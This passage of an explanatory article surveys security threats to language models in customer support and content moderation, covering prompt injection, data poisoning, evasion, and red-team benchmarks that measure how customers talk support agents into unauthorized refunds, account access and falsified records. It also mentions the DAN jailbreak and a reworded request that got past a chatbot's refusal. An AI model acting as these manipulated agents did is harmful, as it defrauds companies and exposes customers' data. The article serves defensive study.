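# Security threats to large language models in customer service and content moderation

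## How language models work in customer service and moderation, and who can influence them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which short piece of text, or token, is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. If the passage describes the task, an LLM can answer a customer or name the rule a post breaks, and companies now use LLMs for both. A support agent is an LLM that talks to customers and can look up or change records through software tools. An LLM moderator judges whether a post breaks a platform's rules.

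In both customer service and content moderation, the model has to read text from strangers, some of whom gain from a wrong answer. For example, a fraudster may want a refund for a parcel that arrived intact, or a spammer may want a post to stay online. The security threats in this field are the ways such people can steer the model, exploit the software around it, or corrupt the data it learns from.

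The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer service and support leaders in April and May 2026 and found that spending on AI had risen by 38%, while overall service budgets had risen by 2%. Yet customers' use of company chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022, according to a July release from Gartner (2026). In content moderation, TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's account of the company's report under the EU's Digital Services Act. That percentage covers automated removal of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much language models contributed.

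### From a customer's message to a refund

For example, a customer of an online shop might write that a lamp arrived broken and ask for a refund. Before the message reaches the model, ordinary software assembles a longer text around it. This text usually starts with instructions from the operator, the company that runs the agent, such as to be polite, discuss only orders and never promise a delivery date. Company policy follows, perhaps a paragraph that allows refunds within 30 days. The software then searches the shop's database and pastes in what it finds, such as the order, the delivery record and notes from earlier conversations. It adds a list of available tools and the customer's message, and the model receives everything as one text.

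The model returns more text, which may be a reply or a tool call. The software shows a reply to the customer. A tool call is a request to other software, for example to issue a refund or send a reset link. It names the action and gives the details, such as a 40-dollar refund on a particular order. The shop's payment software, not the model, pays the refund. The agent's software then adds the outcome to the text, and the model continues from there. These steps may repeat several times for one complaint.

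Between the tool call and the payment, ordinary software can run an authorization check, which tests whether this person may have this action performed. For example, it might compare the order number with the account the customer is logged in to. Persuasive writing cannot change the result because the check does not use the customer's message as input. If a designer leaves the check out and relies on the operator's instructions instead, the model's output alone determines whether a stranger can trigger a payment.

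Security researchers study the whole system around a language model, not only the model itself. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences, and defines an LLM system as a set of components that may include the user interface, databases and processing modules along with the model. The design choices it examines include where the model's input comes from, which resources the system can reach, and whether it keeps learning after launch. The first two create risks for an LLM support agent, because strangers write its input and it is of little use without access to records.

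### From a post to a verdict

Posts reach review when an automated system flags them or a user reports them. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, thousands of contractors have reviewed both kinds of posts, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. An LLM moderator takes over some of this work.

The simplest arrangement is policy-as-prompt, in which the platform gives a general-purpose model its written rules as instructions, along with the post. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) say this is attractive because a platform can change its moderation by editing a sentence instead of retraining a model, but they think the method is too unreliable to use alone. Some companies have built models specifically for moderation. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories and labels posts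 "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

A system may also produce a score, and the platform decides how to act on it. Suppose the score runs from 0 for surely acceptable to 1 for surely violating, and the platform sets thresholds at 0.2 and 0.9. Software removes every post above 0.9, leaves up every post below 0.2, and sends the rest to a person. If the platform lowers the upper threshold to 0.8, it will automatically remove more violating posts but also more acceptable ones. An acceptable post marked as violating is a false positive, and a violating post marked as acceptable is a false negative. If the model stays the same, moving a threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

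The lower threshold matters for security because it can determine which posts skip human review. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that in early 2025 Meta was already using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but it also lets anyone who can push a post's score low enough get past both the model and the human reviewers, at least until a user complains. This kind of attack is called evasion, which means writing prohibited content so that a moderator passes it while people still understand it.

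Published accuracy figures shed little light on evasion. Meta reports its precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content it acted on that really was violating:

precision = correct actions ÷ (correct actions + false positives)

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, meaning that eight or nine of every hundred actions were taken against acceptable content. Precision appears to have improved since December 2024, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put mistakes at one to two in every ten removals, excluding large spam attacks. But precision doesn't count false negatives, so a large amount of violating content could evade detection without changing it.

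Users can appeal decisions they disagree with, and many appeals succeed. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Human moderators now spend much of their time on appeals. Neumann and colleagues describe the work left to them as edge cases, appeals and, increasingly, labelling training data.

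### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

In both the support agent and the LLM moderator, software joins trusted and untrusted text, and nothing inside the model reliably keeps them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this weakness by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the field's contents to the database separately so that the database cannot treat the contents as a command.

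A language model has no second channel of this kind. It takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and a sentence from the operator differs from a sentence in a customer's email only in wording, position and any markers the developer has put around it. Developers use such markers and train models to give some text priority. Neumann and colleagues describe the intended order, in which the model developer's instructions rank highest, followed by those of companies that build on the model and then the end user's. But this ranking is a tendency learned in training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it, and it can fail on a sentence unlike those in the training data.

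A language model can confuse instructions with the data it is judging partly because it represents both in the same way. It first turns each token *t* into a list of numbers, its embedding *e(t)*. In an ordinary model, the word "approve" has the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in the data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes using *R e(t)* for data tokens instead, where *R* is a rotation. The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens but changes the direction of their embeddings, and later layers can use that difference to tell data from instructions. Models with this change scored better on tests of separation, even without dedicated safety training.

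David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The *ASIDE* result is a reason for some caution about "never", because his argument depends on how current models work, and designs can change. Still, a better test score is much weaker than the guarantee a parameterised query gives, because an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that works.

A firmer boundary between instructions and data would also help the moderator more than the support agent. The moderator only has to judge a post, so nothing in the post should count as an instruction. Customers write to a support agent to get something done, so an agent that treated every request as inert data would be safe but useless. It has to act on some requests and refuse others, and marking the message as data does not determine which.

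Attackers can exploit the missing boundary in two ways. In direct prompt injection, a user types text meant to make the model depart from its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the model reads later, such as a form, email or customer record. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. By the same reasoning, a post that contains instructions for the moderating model is an indirect injection, while a post that only disguises its meaning is evasion.

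In customer service, the two positions can carry different powers. In a sensibly built system, someone who types into the chat window has the rights of one customer account. Text in a record may stay there until a staff member's assistant opens it, and the model then reads it with the staff member's rights. In both cases, an attacker can do more harm if the model can call tools. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

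### Where labels and ratings enter training

Most companies start with a general model and adapt it. A different set of people can influence the model at that stage than once it is finished.

To adapt a model to moderation, a company collects example posts and labels each with an answer, such as "violating" or "acceptable". Training software runs the model on each example, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the labelled answer more probable. Over many thousands of examples, these small adjustments change the model's behaviour. The software cannot check whether a label is right, so if enough labels are wrong in the same direction, the model learns the error as well as it would have learned the correct rule.

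These labels often come from everyday enforcement. Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions human reviewers had made in past appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. If so, anyone who can sway an appeal also has a small influence on the next model.

Companies also use labels to calculate the figures by which they judge their systems. Late in 2025, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The change in labelling was not an attack, but it raised the estimate by about half. Corrupted labels could presumably distort estimates as much, affecting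 the model and also misleading the people who check it.

Support agents can learn from customers more directly through preference feedback, which consists of ratings or choices between answers that a company uses to train a model. A customer presses a thumbs-up button or picks the better of two replies, and training makes replies like the favoured one more likely. Companies also collect ratings just to monitor a product's performance, so a rating button does not prove that the ratings are used for training.

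Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. An attacker may add false examples or change only the labels of existing ones, which is called label flipping.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the OECD's summary, its classes include evasion, poisoning, and direct and indirect prompt injection. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* notes that the taxonomy also identifies the stage at which each attack can occur. The stage matters to a company with a support agent or a moderator. An attack on a running system takes effect within seconds. The attacker usually sees the result and can try again, and the influence ends once the text leaves the model's input. An attack on training may take months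 to show and then affects every user. Deleting the bad data does not repair the model, so the company has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. But the attacker has little control over which examples the company selects and often cannot tell whether the attempt worked.

Some cases fall between influencing a model in training and influencing it in use. An assistant may save notes from one conversation and read them in another, so a customer's words can affect later conversations without any further training. A post that gets past a moderator may later appear in training data labeled "acceptable".

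### Entry points

The table lists the places where somebody can write text, or leave a judgement, that later reaches a model.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the model reads it | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message to a support agent | Anyone who can open the chat | At once | Money, account access, private data |
| Forms, emails and customer records | Customers, suppliers, sometimes any stranger with the address | Later, when software retrieves the item | Money, account access, private data, possibly with a staff member's rights |
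| Help pages and policy documents | Staff, and outsiders where the company includes a public forum | Whenever a search returns the page | Money, through wrong terms offered to many customers |
| Notes saved from earlier conversations | Customers, through what they tell the agent | In later conversations | Money or private data, possibly other people's |
| Posts, comments and profiles | Any user of the platform | On publication or after a report | Visibility of posts |
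| User reports and appeals | Any user, including organised groups | During review | Visibility of posts, account access, later versions of the model through new labels |
| Labels on training examples | Reviewers, contractors, volunteers | During the next round of training | Later versions of the moderator |
| Ratings and choices between answers | Customers | During the next round of training, if the company uses them | Later versions of the support agent |
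| Operator instructions and written rules | Authorised staff | With every request | All of the above |

Only the access in the last row normally requires an insider or a break-in. The other rows describe access that people get through ordinary activity, such as a customer filling in the delivery note on a form or a reviewer labeling posts as part of the job.

### Meta's March 2026 announcement

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI for both customer service and content moderation. Meta (2026) described a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that would answer questions at any hour, typically in under five seconds. It would also reset passwords, change privacy and profile settings, report scams, and show users why Meta had taken down a post and how to appeal. Meta had begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with some cases in the United States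 and Canada. Helping these users is especially risky, because a person locked out of an account and a person trying to steal it make much the same request. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that hackers later tricked the support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

For moderation, Meta promised more advanced systems "over the next few years" and less reliance on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta said that in early tests they found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says each system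 must consistently outperform the company's current methods, in comparison with its most experienced reviewers, before it makes real decisions.

The change came faster than "the next few years" suggests. Citing the *Financial Times*, heise reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests by June 2026, and that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson applies the 90% target to all content review, but the narrower version is probably safer, since The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also limits the target to some content types. According to The Decoder, Meta had used Google's Gemini for both moderation and support, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Attackers can easily experiment in the support chat window, and if moderation uses the same model, a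 weakness they find there may carry over.

Some Meta employees dispute how well the systems work. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that several told *The Guardian* in November that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes legitimate posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Such a count can also rise because more people know to report to the group, and it does not separate AI errors from other removals. All of this is rather thin evidence about security. Meta's percentages are averages, and a system can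 beat human reviewers on average while failing on the few posts written by people who have worked out how to mislead it.

Meta did reserve some decisions for people. Its experts would still write the policies and train and evaluate the systems, and people would continue to "play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals of account disablement and reports to law enforcement. Meta specifies on a more detailed page that people make the *final* decision on appeals of account disablement, but users may have trouble getting that far. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often more AI. Both accounts can be true if software handles the early rounds of an appeal and a person handles only the last. In that case, a model reads what users write in their appeals, including users who were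 rightly banned.

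## Customers who persuade a support agent to break company policy

A customer can get a support agent to break company policy without typing anything that looks like an attack. For example, a shop may refund late returns only if the item is faulty. Its database holds the delivery date, but only the customer knows whether a watch still works. If the customer lies, the agent can apply the policy correctly and still give an undeserved refund. The agent may also believe a claim it could have checked in the database, such as that a supervisor has approved an exception. Researchers have measured this second failure, in which the agent breaks a rule in its own instructions.

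Lies like these can be a form of direct prompt injection, but they more closely resemble the lies people tell human staff, which security researchers call social engineering. Customers may assert false premises, omit facts that would disqualify the request, claim authority or earlier approval, appeal to sympathy or urgency, or keep asking after a refusal. These tactics can get them a refund, a store credit, or details of somebody else's purchases.

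Persistence works partly because the agent generates a new reply to each message, and the customer needs only one that breaks policy. If each message had an independent 5% chance of success, a customer who sent 15 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Real replies aren't independent, because the model generates each one from the conversation so far. An earlier refusal can make another more likely, but the customer's story can also make the agent more likely to give in.

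Training for helpfulness probably makes support agents easier to persuade. Developers use preference feedback to make models helpful, and people tend to prefer an answer that solves their problem to one that turns them down. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* that this worsens a basic weakness, the tendency of agents to give the policy and the customer's request equal weight.

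### Attackers who know the policy

Nakash and colleagues at IBM tested this weakness in June 2025. They built an automated attacker called CRAFT and a set of test cases called τ-break. They started from τ-bench, a benchmark in which one LLM plays a customer and another plays a support agent with a written policy, working tools and a fictional database.

τ-bench measures whether the agent completes its task, so the researchers first had to establish which actions would break the rules. For an airline, they ran an agent with no policy on all 50 tasks and looked for actions that the correct solution did not contain. They inspected these by hand and kept 20 tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For a shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which produced another 30 cases. An attack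 succeeded only if the agent took the particular forbidden action. An agent that merely got muddled did not count.

CRAFT gives the attacker the agent's full policy and uses several LLM components to analyse it, plan a deception and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns. With GPT-4o as the attacker, CRAFT succeeded in 70% of airline conversations against a GPT-4o agent. Against agents running other models, the rate ranged from 54% for DeepSeek-V3 to 80% for Qwen2.5-70B, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 in between. In shop conversations, where the agent had to enforce a single clear rule, success ranged from 2.5% against GPT-4o to 32% against Qwen.

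A simulated customer who pursued the forbidden request with no strategy still succeeded in 42.5% of airline conversations with GPT-4o. Against DeepSeek-V3, CRAFT's planning raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. So a large part of the problem was that the agents applied the airline's rules badly, even against a customer with no strategy.

A customer who fails can open another chat. To measure the effect of repeated attempts, the researchers ran each case four times and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs succeeds. For *n* runs with *c* successes:

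pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two of four runs succeed, pass@1 is 50% and pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Pass@4 was 85% for the GPT-4o airline agent, so CRAFT succeeded at least once in 17 of the 20 cases. Against Qwen, it did so in all 20. CRAFT did not use information from earlier runs, so a customer who remembered what had nearly worked might do better.

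Generic tricks worked much less often. DAN, a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to act without restrictions, succeeded in 35% of the airline conversations, less often than the customer with no strategy. CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70% to 55% when the researchers removed its analysis of the policy. Many airlines publish their fare rules, but a company's internal guidance to its agents is often private, so the 70% figure assumes a well-informed attacker.

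The researchers also tried three defences that changed only the text the agent read and added no authorization check. They told the agent to rank the policy above the customer's messages, repeated the whole policy before every reply, or repeated only the parts relevant to the request. Repeating the relevant parts worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded at least once in four attempts in more than 80% of cases, averaged across the agents.

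The test had only 20 airline cases, so a single case changes pass@4 by five percentage points. The customers and company were also synthetic, and newer models have since replaced all five agents.

### First replies in ten kinds of service

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, December 2025) presents a benchmark of 100 attack scripts across ten services, including airlines, hotels, banks, car dealers and healthcare portals. Zhang gave each of five models a description of the service and one hostile message, and scored only the first reply. The models had no tools, so they could promise a refund but not pay one.

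Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how far it went along with the attack, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. Attacks on airline support succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with 28% for hotel front desks and roughly 2–6% for healthcare portals, housing services and second-hand marketplaces. There were only ten scripts per service on average, so the airline attacks may have succeeded more often simply because their scripts were better written. Zhang warns against generalizing from this ranking.

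After adjusting for the service and the judge, Zhang estimated these success rates by model:

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

How easily customers can manipulate a given model depends on the attack and the service, so there is no single number for it. Zhang's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 8.5% of the time, while CRAFT's airline attacks succeeded 70% of the time. Both figures may be right, because a single scripted message, as in Zhang, is much easier to resist than an attacker who knows the policy and has 30 turns, as in CRAFT. Zhang's figure is also an average over ten services, some of which hardly ever failed.

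Zhang's judges add uncertainty to the results. The two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the five models tested, so each scored its own replies. Their scores ranked the attack classes in the same order. The most effective class, which splits a request into harmless-looking parts, succeeded about 26% of the time. But both judges were given only text, so this agreement does not establish that a real agent would have made the payment.

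### Attackers who cannot see the policy

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested an agent in long conversations with a less well-informed attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer. It could not see the policy, the agent's instructions or the list of tools, and had to infer the limits from the agent's replies. The agent worked for a fictional shop and had 33 working tools. The shop's policy explicitly prohibited what each attacker wanted, so every successful attack broke a written rule.

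The benchmark has 2,852 tasks, of which 2,024 are attacks and 828 are legitimate requests. All derive from 40 handwritten tasks in 17 families, such as redirecting a password-reset link, obtaining a refund through an unapproved route, or seeing someone else's pharmacy purchases. Software made copies with new names and order numbers, and other versions changed the customer's tone or spread the request over more messages. The benchmark therefore repeats 17 kinds of attack many times and is much less varied than a reader might expect from its size.

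In one published conversation, a shop's policy required a technician to inspect a damaged sofa before the shop replaced it. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, sent the replacement although no technician had visited, and it entered a technician's finding in the order record. The shop would have lost a sofa and had a false record that made the transaction look proper.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues call their main measure the attack-induced failure rate. An agent fails if it calls a forbidden tool or if the final database differs from the safe outcome. The safe outcome often includes a legitimate action. For example, a customer who has failed to get a refund sent to a new gift card may then accept one on a card already linked to the account. An agent that resisted every earlier attempt still fails if it refuses this request.

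The researchers defend this choice by saying that a support agent has to be safe and useful in the same conversation. That is reasonable, but a company worried about theft also needs to know how often the agent gave something away. The table uses the researchers' own breakdown to separate safety from usefulness. The first three columns of figures cover the basic attacks with a polite customer, and the last covers attacks that follow an unrelated legitimate request. Rows may not add up because of rounding.

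| Support agent | All failures | Unauthorized action | Legitimate request not completed | All failures, after an unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.4% | 24.8% | 23.5% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 22.1% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 12.4% | 23.5% | 50.6% |
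| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 13.4% | 20.1% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 39.3% | 17.3% | 22.0% | 56.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of conversations but took an unauthorized action in only 6%. The models differed widely in how often they took unauthorized actions, but they left the legitimate request unfinished at similar rates. Without an attack, the agents completed about 93% of the related legitimate tasks, so the attack probably caused many of the unfinished requests, though the benchmark's definition of a safe outcome might account for some. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash each failed every copy of two task families, which is odd given how well they did on others.

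Hashemi Rad and colleagues report that their attacks raised the failure rate by "17.53%" over four simpler methods, meaning percentage points. The simpler methods averaged 21.74% and the new attacks 39.27%, a relative increase of about 81%. One of the simpler methods, which gave the attacker a goal but no strategy, had a failure rate of 20.5%, close to the 21.0% for a standard persuasion technique. As with CRAFT, a story built for the particular situation was much more effective than a generic technique, which added little to plain asking.

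### An honest request before the attack

The last column of the table covers a version called TrustPrime, in which the customer first makes an unrelated, legitimate request, such as naming an approved person to collect an order, then attacks in the same conversation. The failure rate rose from 39.27% to 56.28%. The reported "17.01%" is again a difference in percentage points; the relative increase is about 43%.

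Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the rise to trust built up by the first request. Length alone does not seem to explain it. For two agents, the failure rate was 57% in these conversations and 40% in basic attacks spread over a similar number of messages. When the researchers sent two agents the full policy again just before the attack, the combined failure rate was about the same, at 51.3% with the reminder and 50.4% without it. IBM's policy reminders had helped a little, but those came before every reply.

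Trust may be too definite an explanation for the rise in failures, because the agent has already confirmed the customer's account details when the attack starts and might treat that as clearance for a different request. GPT-5.6 Sol also rewrote each attack to fit the longer conversation and exploit the rapport, so adding the earlier request was not the only change. Failures rose in 13 of the 17 families, but three families account for about two thirds of the total rise when all 17 are weighted equally. In one of those three, which involved promotional credits, the failure rate rose from 7% to 91%.

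Treating the 17 families as a sample of possible attacks gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 30 percentage points for the TrustPrime effect, and 5 to 31 points for the advantage over the simpler methods. Both effects are probably real, but their sizes are very uncertain.

### Scoring refusal and usefulness together

An agent could resist every attack by refusing everything. Hashemi Rad and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Paired Selective Trustworthiness (PST), which gives credit for refusing an attack only to the extent that the agent can also serve honest customers with similar requests. For *n* attacks:

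PST = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + rₙcₙ) ÷ n

For each attack, *r* is 1 if the agent handled it safely and explicitly refused the forbidden request, and 0 otherwise. The value *c* is the share of matching legitimate tasks that the agent completed in separate conversations.

Suppose an agent faces four attacks and refuses three. For those three, it completes all of the matching legitimate tasks for one, half for another and none for the last. It also completes all the tasks that match the attack that succeeded. Its PST is (1 × 1 + 1 × ½ + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) ÷ 4, or 37.5%, although it refused 75% of the attacks. An agent that refused every request would score zero. In the basic tests, PST ranged from 43% for Mistral-Large-3 to 66% for Claude Opus 4.8.

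PST was useful for comparing two defences that examine a tool call before it changes anything. Tool-Guard is a set of authorization checks, written in ordinary code and based on the shop's policy. It uses the proposed call, the database and earlier tool results, but not what the customer said. Policy-Guard is a second LLM that reads the policy, the conversation and a checklist for the tool, then passes or blocks the call. If either defence blocks a call, the agent receives an explanation and can continue.

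Tool-Guard lowered the average failure rate by 8.35 percentage points, to about 31%, and Policy-Guard lowered it by 9.41 points, to about 30%. Hashemi Rad and colleagues describe this protection as limited, but that understates its effect on unauthorized actions. These fell by more than half, from 17.3% of conversations to 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 6.6% with Policy-Guard. Neither defence reduced the number of legitimate requests left unfinished, which is unsurprising because blocking bad tool calls does not help an agent complete good ones.

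Of 1,242 legitimate conversations, Tool-Guard intervened in 32 and Policy-Guard in 307. Tool-Guard blocked only calls that the task did not authorize. Many of Policy-Guard's blocks only delayed a call until the agent had completed a step such as asking for confirmation, but in 101 conversations it permanently blocked a call that should have been allowed, and 100 of those conversations failed. Average PST therefore rose by 8.6 points with Tool-Guard but only 2.0 with Policy-Guard. A shop may decide that two percentage points fewer unauthorized actions are not worth so many failed conversations with honest customers.

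### From test scores to losses

A company's loss from this kind of manipulation depends on more than its agent's failure rate:

loss = attempts × share that succeed × average value × share the company cannot recover

The benchmarks estimate only the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose 17% succeed, the average refund is 40 dollars and the company recovers half the money. It would lose 34 dollars a month if customers made ten attempts, and 34,000 dollars if they made 10,000. None of the three studies shows which figure is closer for a given business.

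Tests with simulated attackers could overestimate or underestimate the risk from real customers. Unlike an LLM playing a customer, a real customer has an account, a payment card and perhaps a reputation to lose. Real companies also set refund limits and require approvals. But fraudsters can share successful tactics and repeat them across many accounts, and people may invent stories that no model has tried. Nakash and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic setting may miss some of this creativity.

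LLM judges are less of a concern in TACT-Bench than in Zhang's study. Hashemi Rad and colleagues mostly compare databases and tool calls, and use an LLM judge to decide whether the agent clearly refused and whether two free-text entries mean the same. Human annotators agreed with the judge in 95% and 91% of the cases they checked. The results are good measurements of what happened in a simulated shop and make the ranking of defences fairly credible, but they don't measure how many people will attack a real shop.

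Companies do not seem to have published figures on what they lose this way, and the public evidence is largely anecdotal. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a February 2026 Reddit post about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into increasingly large discounts, until it produced a coupon code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. If the story is accurate, ordinary software prevented the loss after the model had issued the code.

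### Free use of a company's model

Some people use a company's support agent only to get free access to the underlying LLM. The company usually pays for each token the model reads and writes, so if someone gets the agent to write computer code, the company pays for it.

CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that people got Amazon's customer service bot to produce code and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The outlet replicated the misuse. The restaurant chain Chipotle said that a similar, widely shared example involving its own bot was fake, and that the bot did not use generative AI.

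In the same article, the security specialist Nik Kale estimated that a normal support exchange uses 200–300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000, at roughly ten times the cost. If 5% of conversations cost ten times as much as the rest, they raise the total bill by 45% and account for about a third of it. Other experts were less concerned. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anybody would bother when ChatGPT has a free version, and Nader Henein of Gartner said most large organizations have flat-rate plans or run their own models. Kale replied that free accounts have limits and support bots often don't.

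Large-scale abuse would presumably require automation. Brejlová, in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, describes a demonstration in Prague in November 2026 by Chema Alonso, a security researcher and vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare. A comic shop's chatbot refused to write code for him, then did so after he reworded the request. Alonso also showed that an outsider could put a programming interface around such a bot and offer its capacity to other users. He suggested that this might attract criminals looking for AI tools. The demonstration does not show how often this happens.

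A company can cap the length of answers, limit each visitor's usage, or flag conversations that don't look like support. Any of these measures can also hinder a customer with a long and complicated problem. The financial risk is still easier to contain than refund fraud, because the company can measure its token use exactly but may not be able to tell a fraudulent refund from an honest one.

### What a company owes when its bot promises too much

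A support agent without any tools can still cost a company money, because customers may act on what it tells them. The best-known case involved no attack. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but did not get the reduction.

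The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

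Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and should have paid 979.48, so the damages were 650.88 dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the case does not show that an LLM failed. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, but considers it a useful reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools.

A more recent dispute ended without a ruling. In 2026 BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer 27,162.79 dollars for his car, the exact amount he still owed on it. He proposed 28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot*. A sales consultant then called to withdraw the offer. The bot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe*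 (2026). The dealership honoured the original offer after media scrutiny, according to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026).

Regulators take much the same view as the tribunal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds businesses responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises businesses to have an experienced person regularly review the agent's refund conversations, and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. In the United States, Utah's consumer protection director, Katie Hass, said that "the chatbot did it" would not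 excuse deceptive practices, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*.

It is less clear what a company owes someone who manipulated its bot on purpose. The question dates back at least to when users tricked a ChatGPT-powered bot at an American Chevrolet dealership into offering cars at very low prices, as The Decoder reported. Hinojosa argues that businesses should answer for their bots under the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a company when its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that its agent is authorized to make a deal. Both this doctrine and the law applied in *Moffatt* depend on what a reasonable customer would believe. A customer who spends an hour pushing a discount up to 80% would probably have a harder time convincing a tribunal than Moffatt, who asked a simple question and trusted the answer.

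## Instructions hidden in forms, emails and customer records

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text somewhere the company will store it, and an agent reads it later while working for somebody else. Unlike a customer who talks a support agent into a refund, the attacker does not have to be in the conversation.

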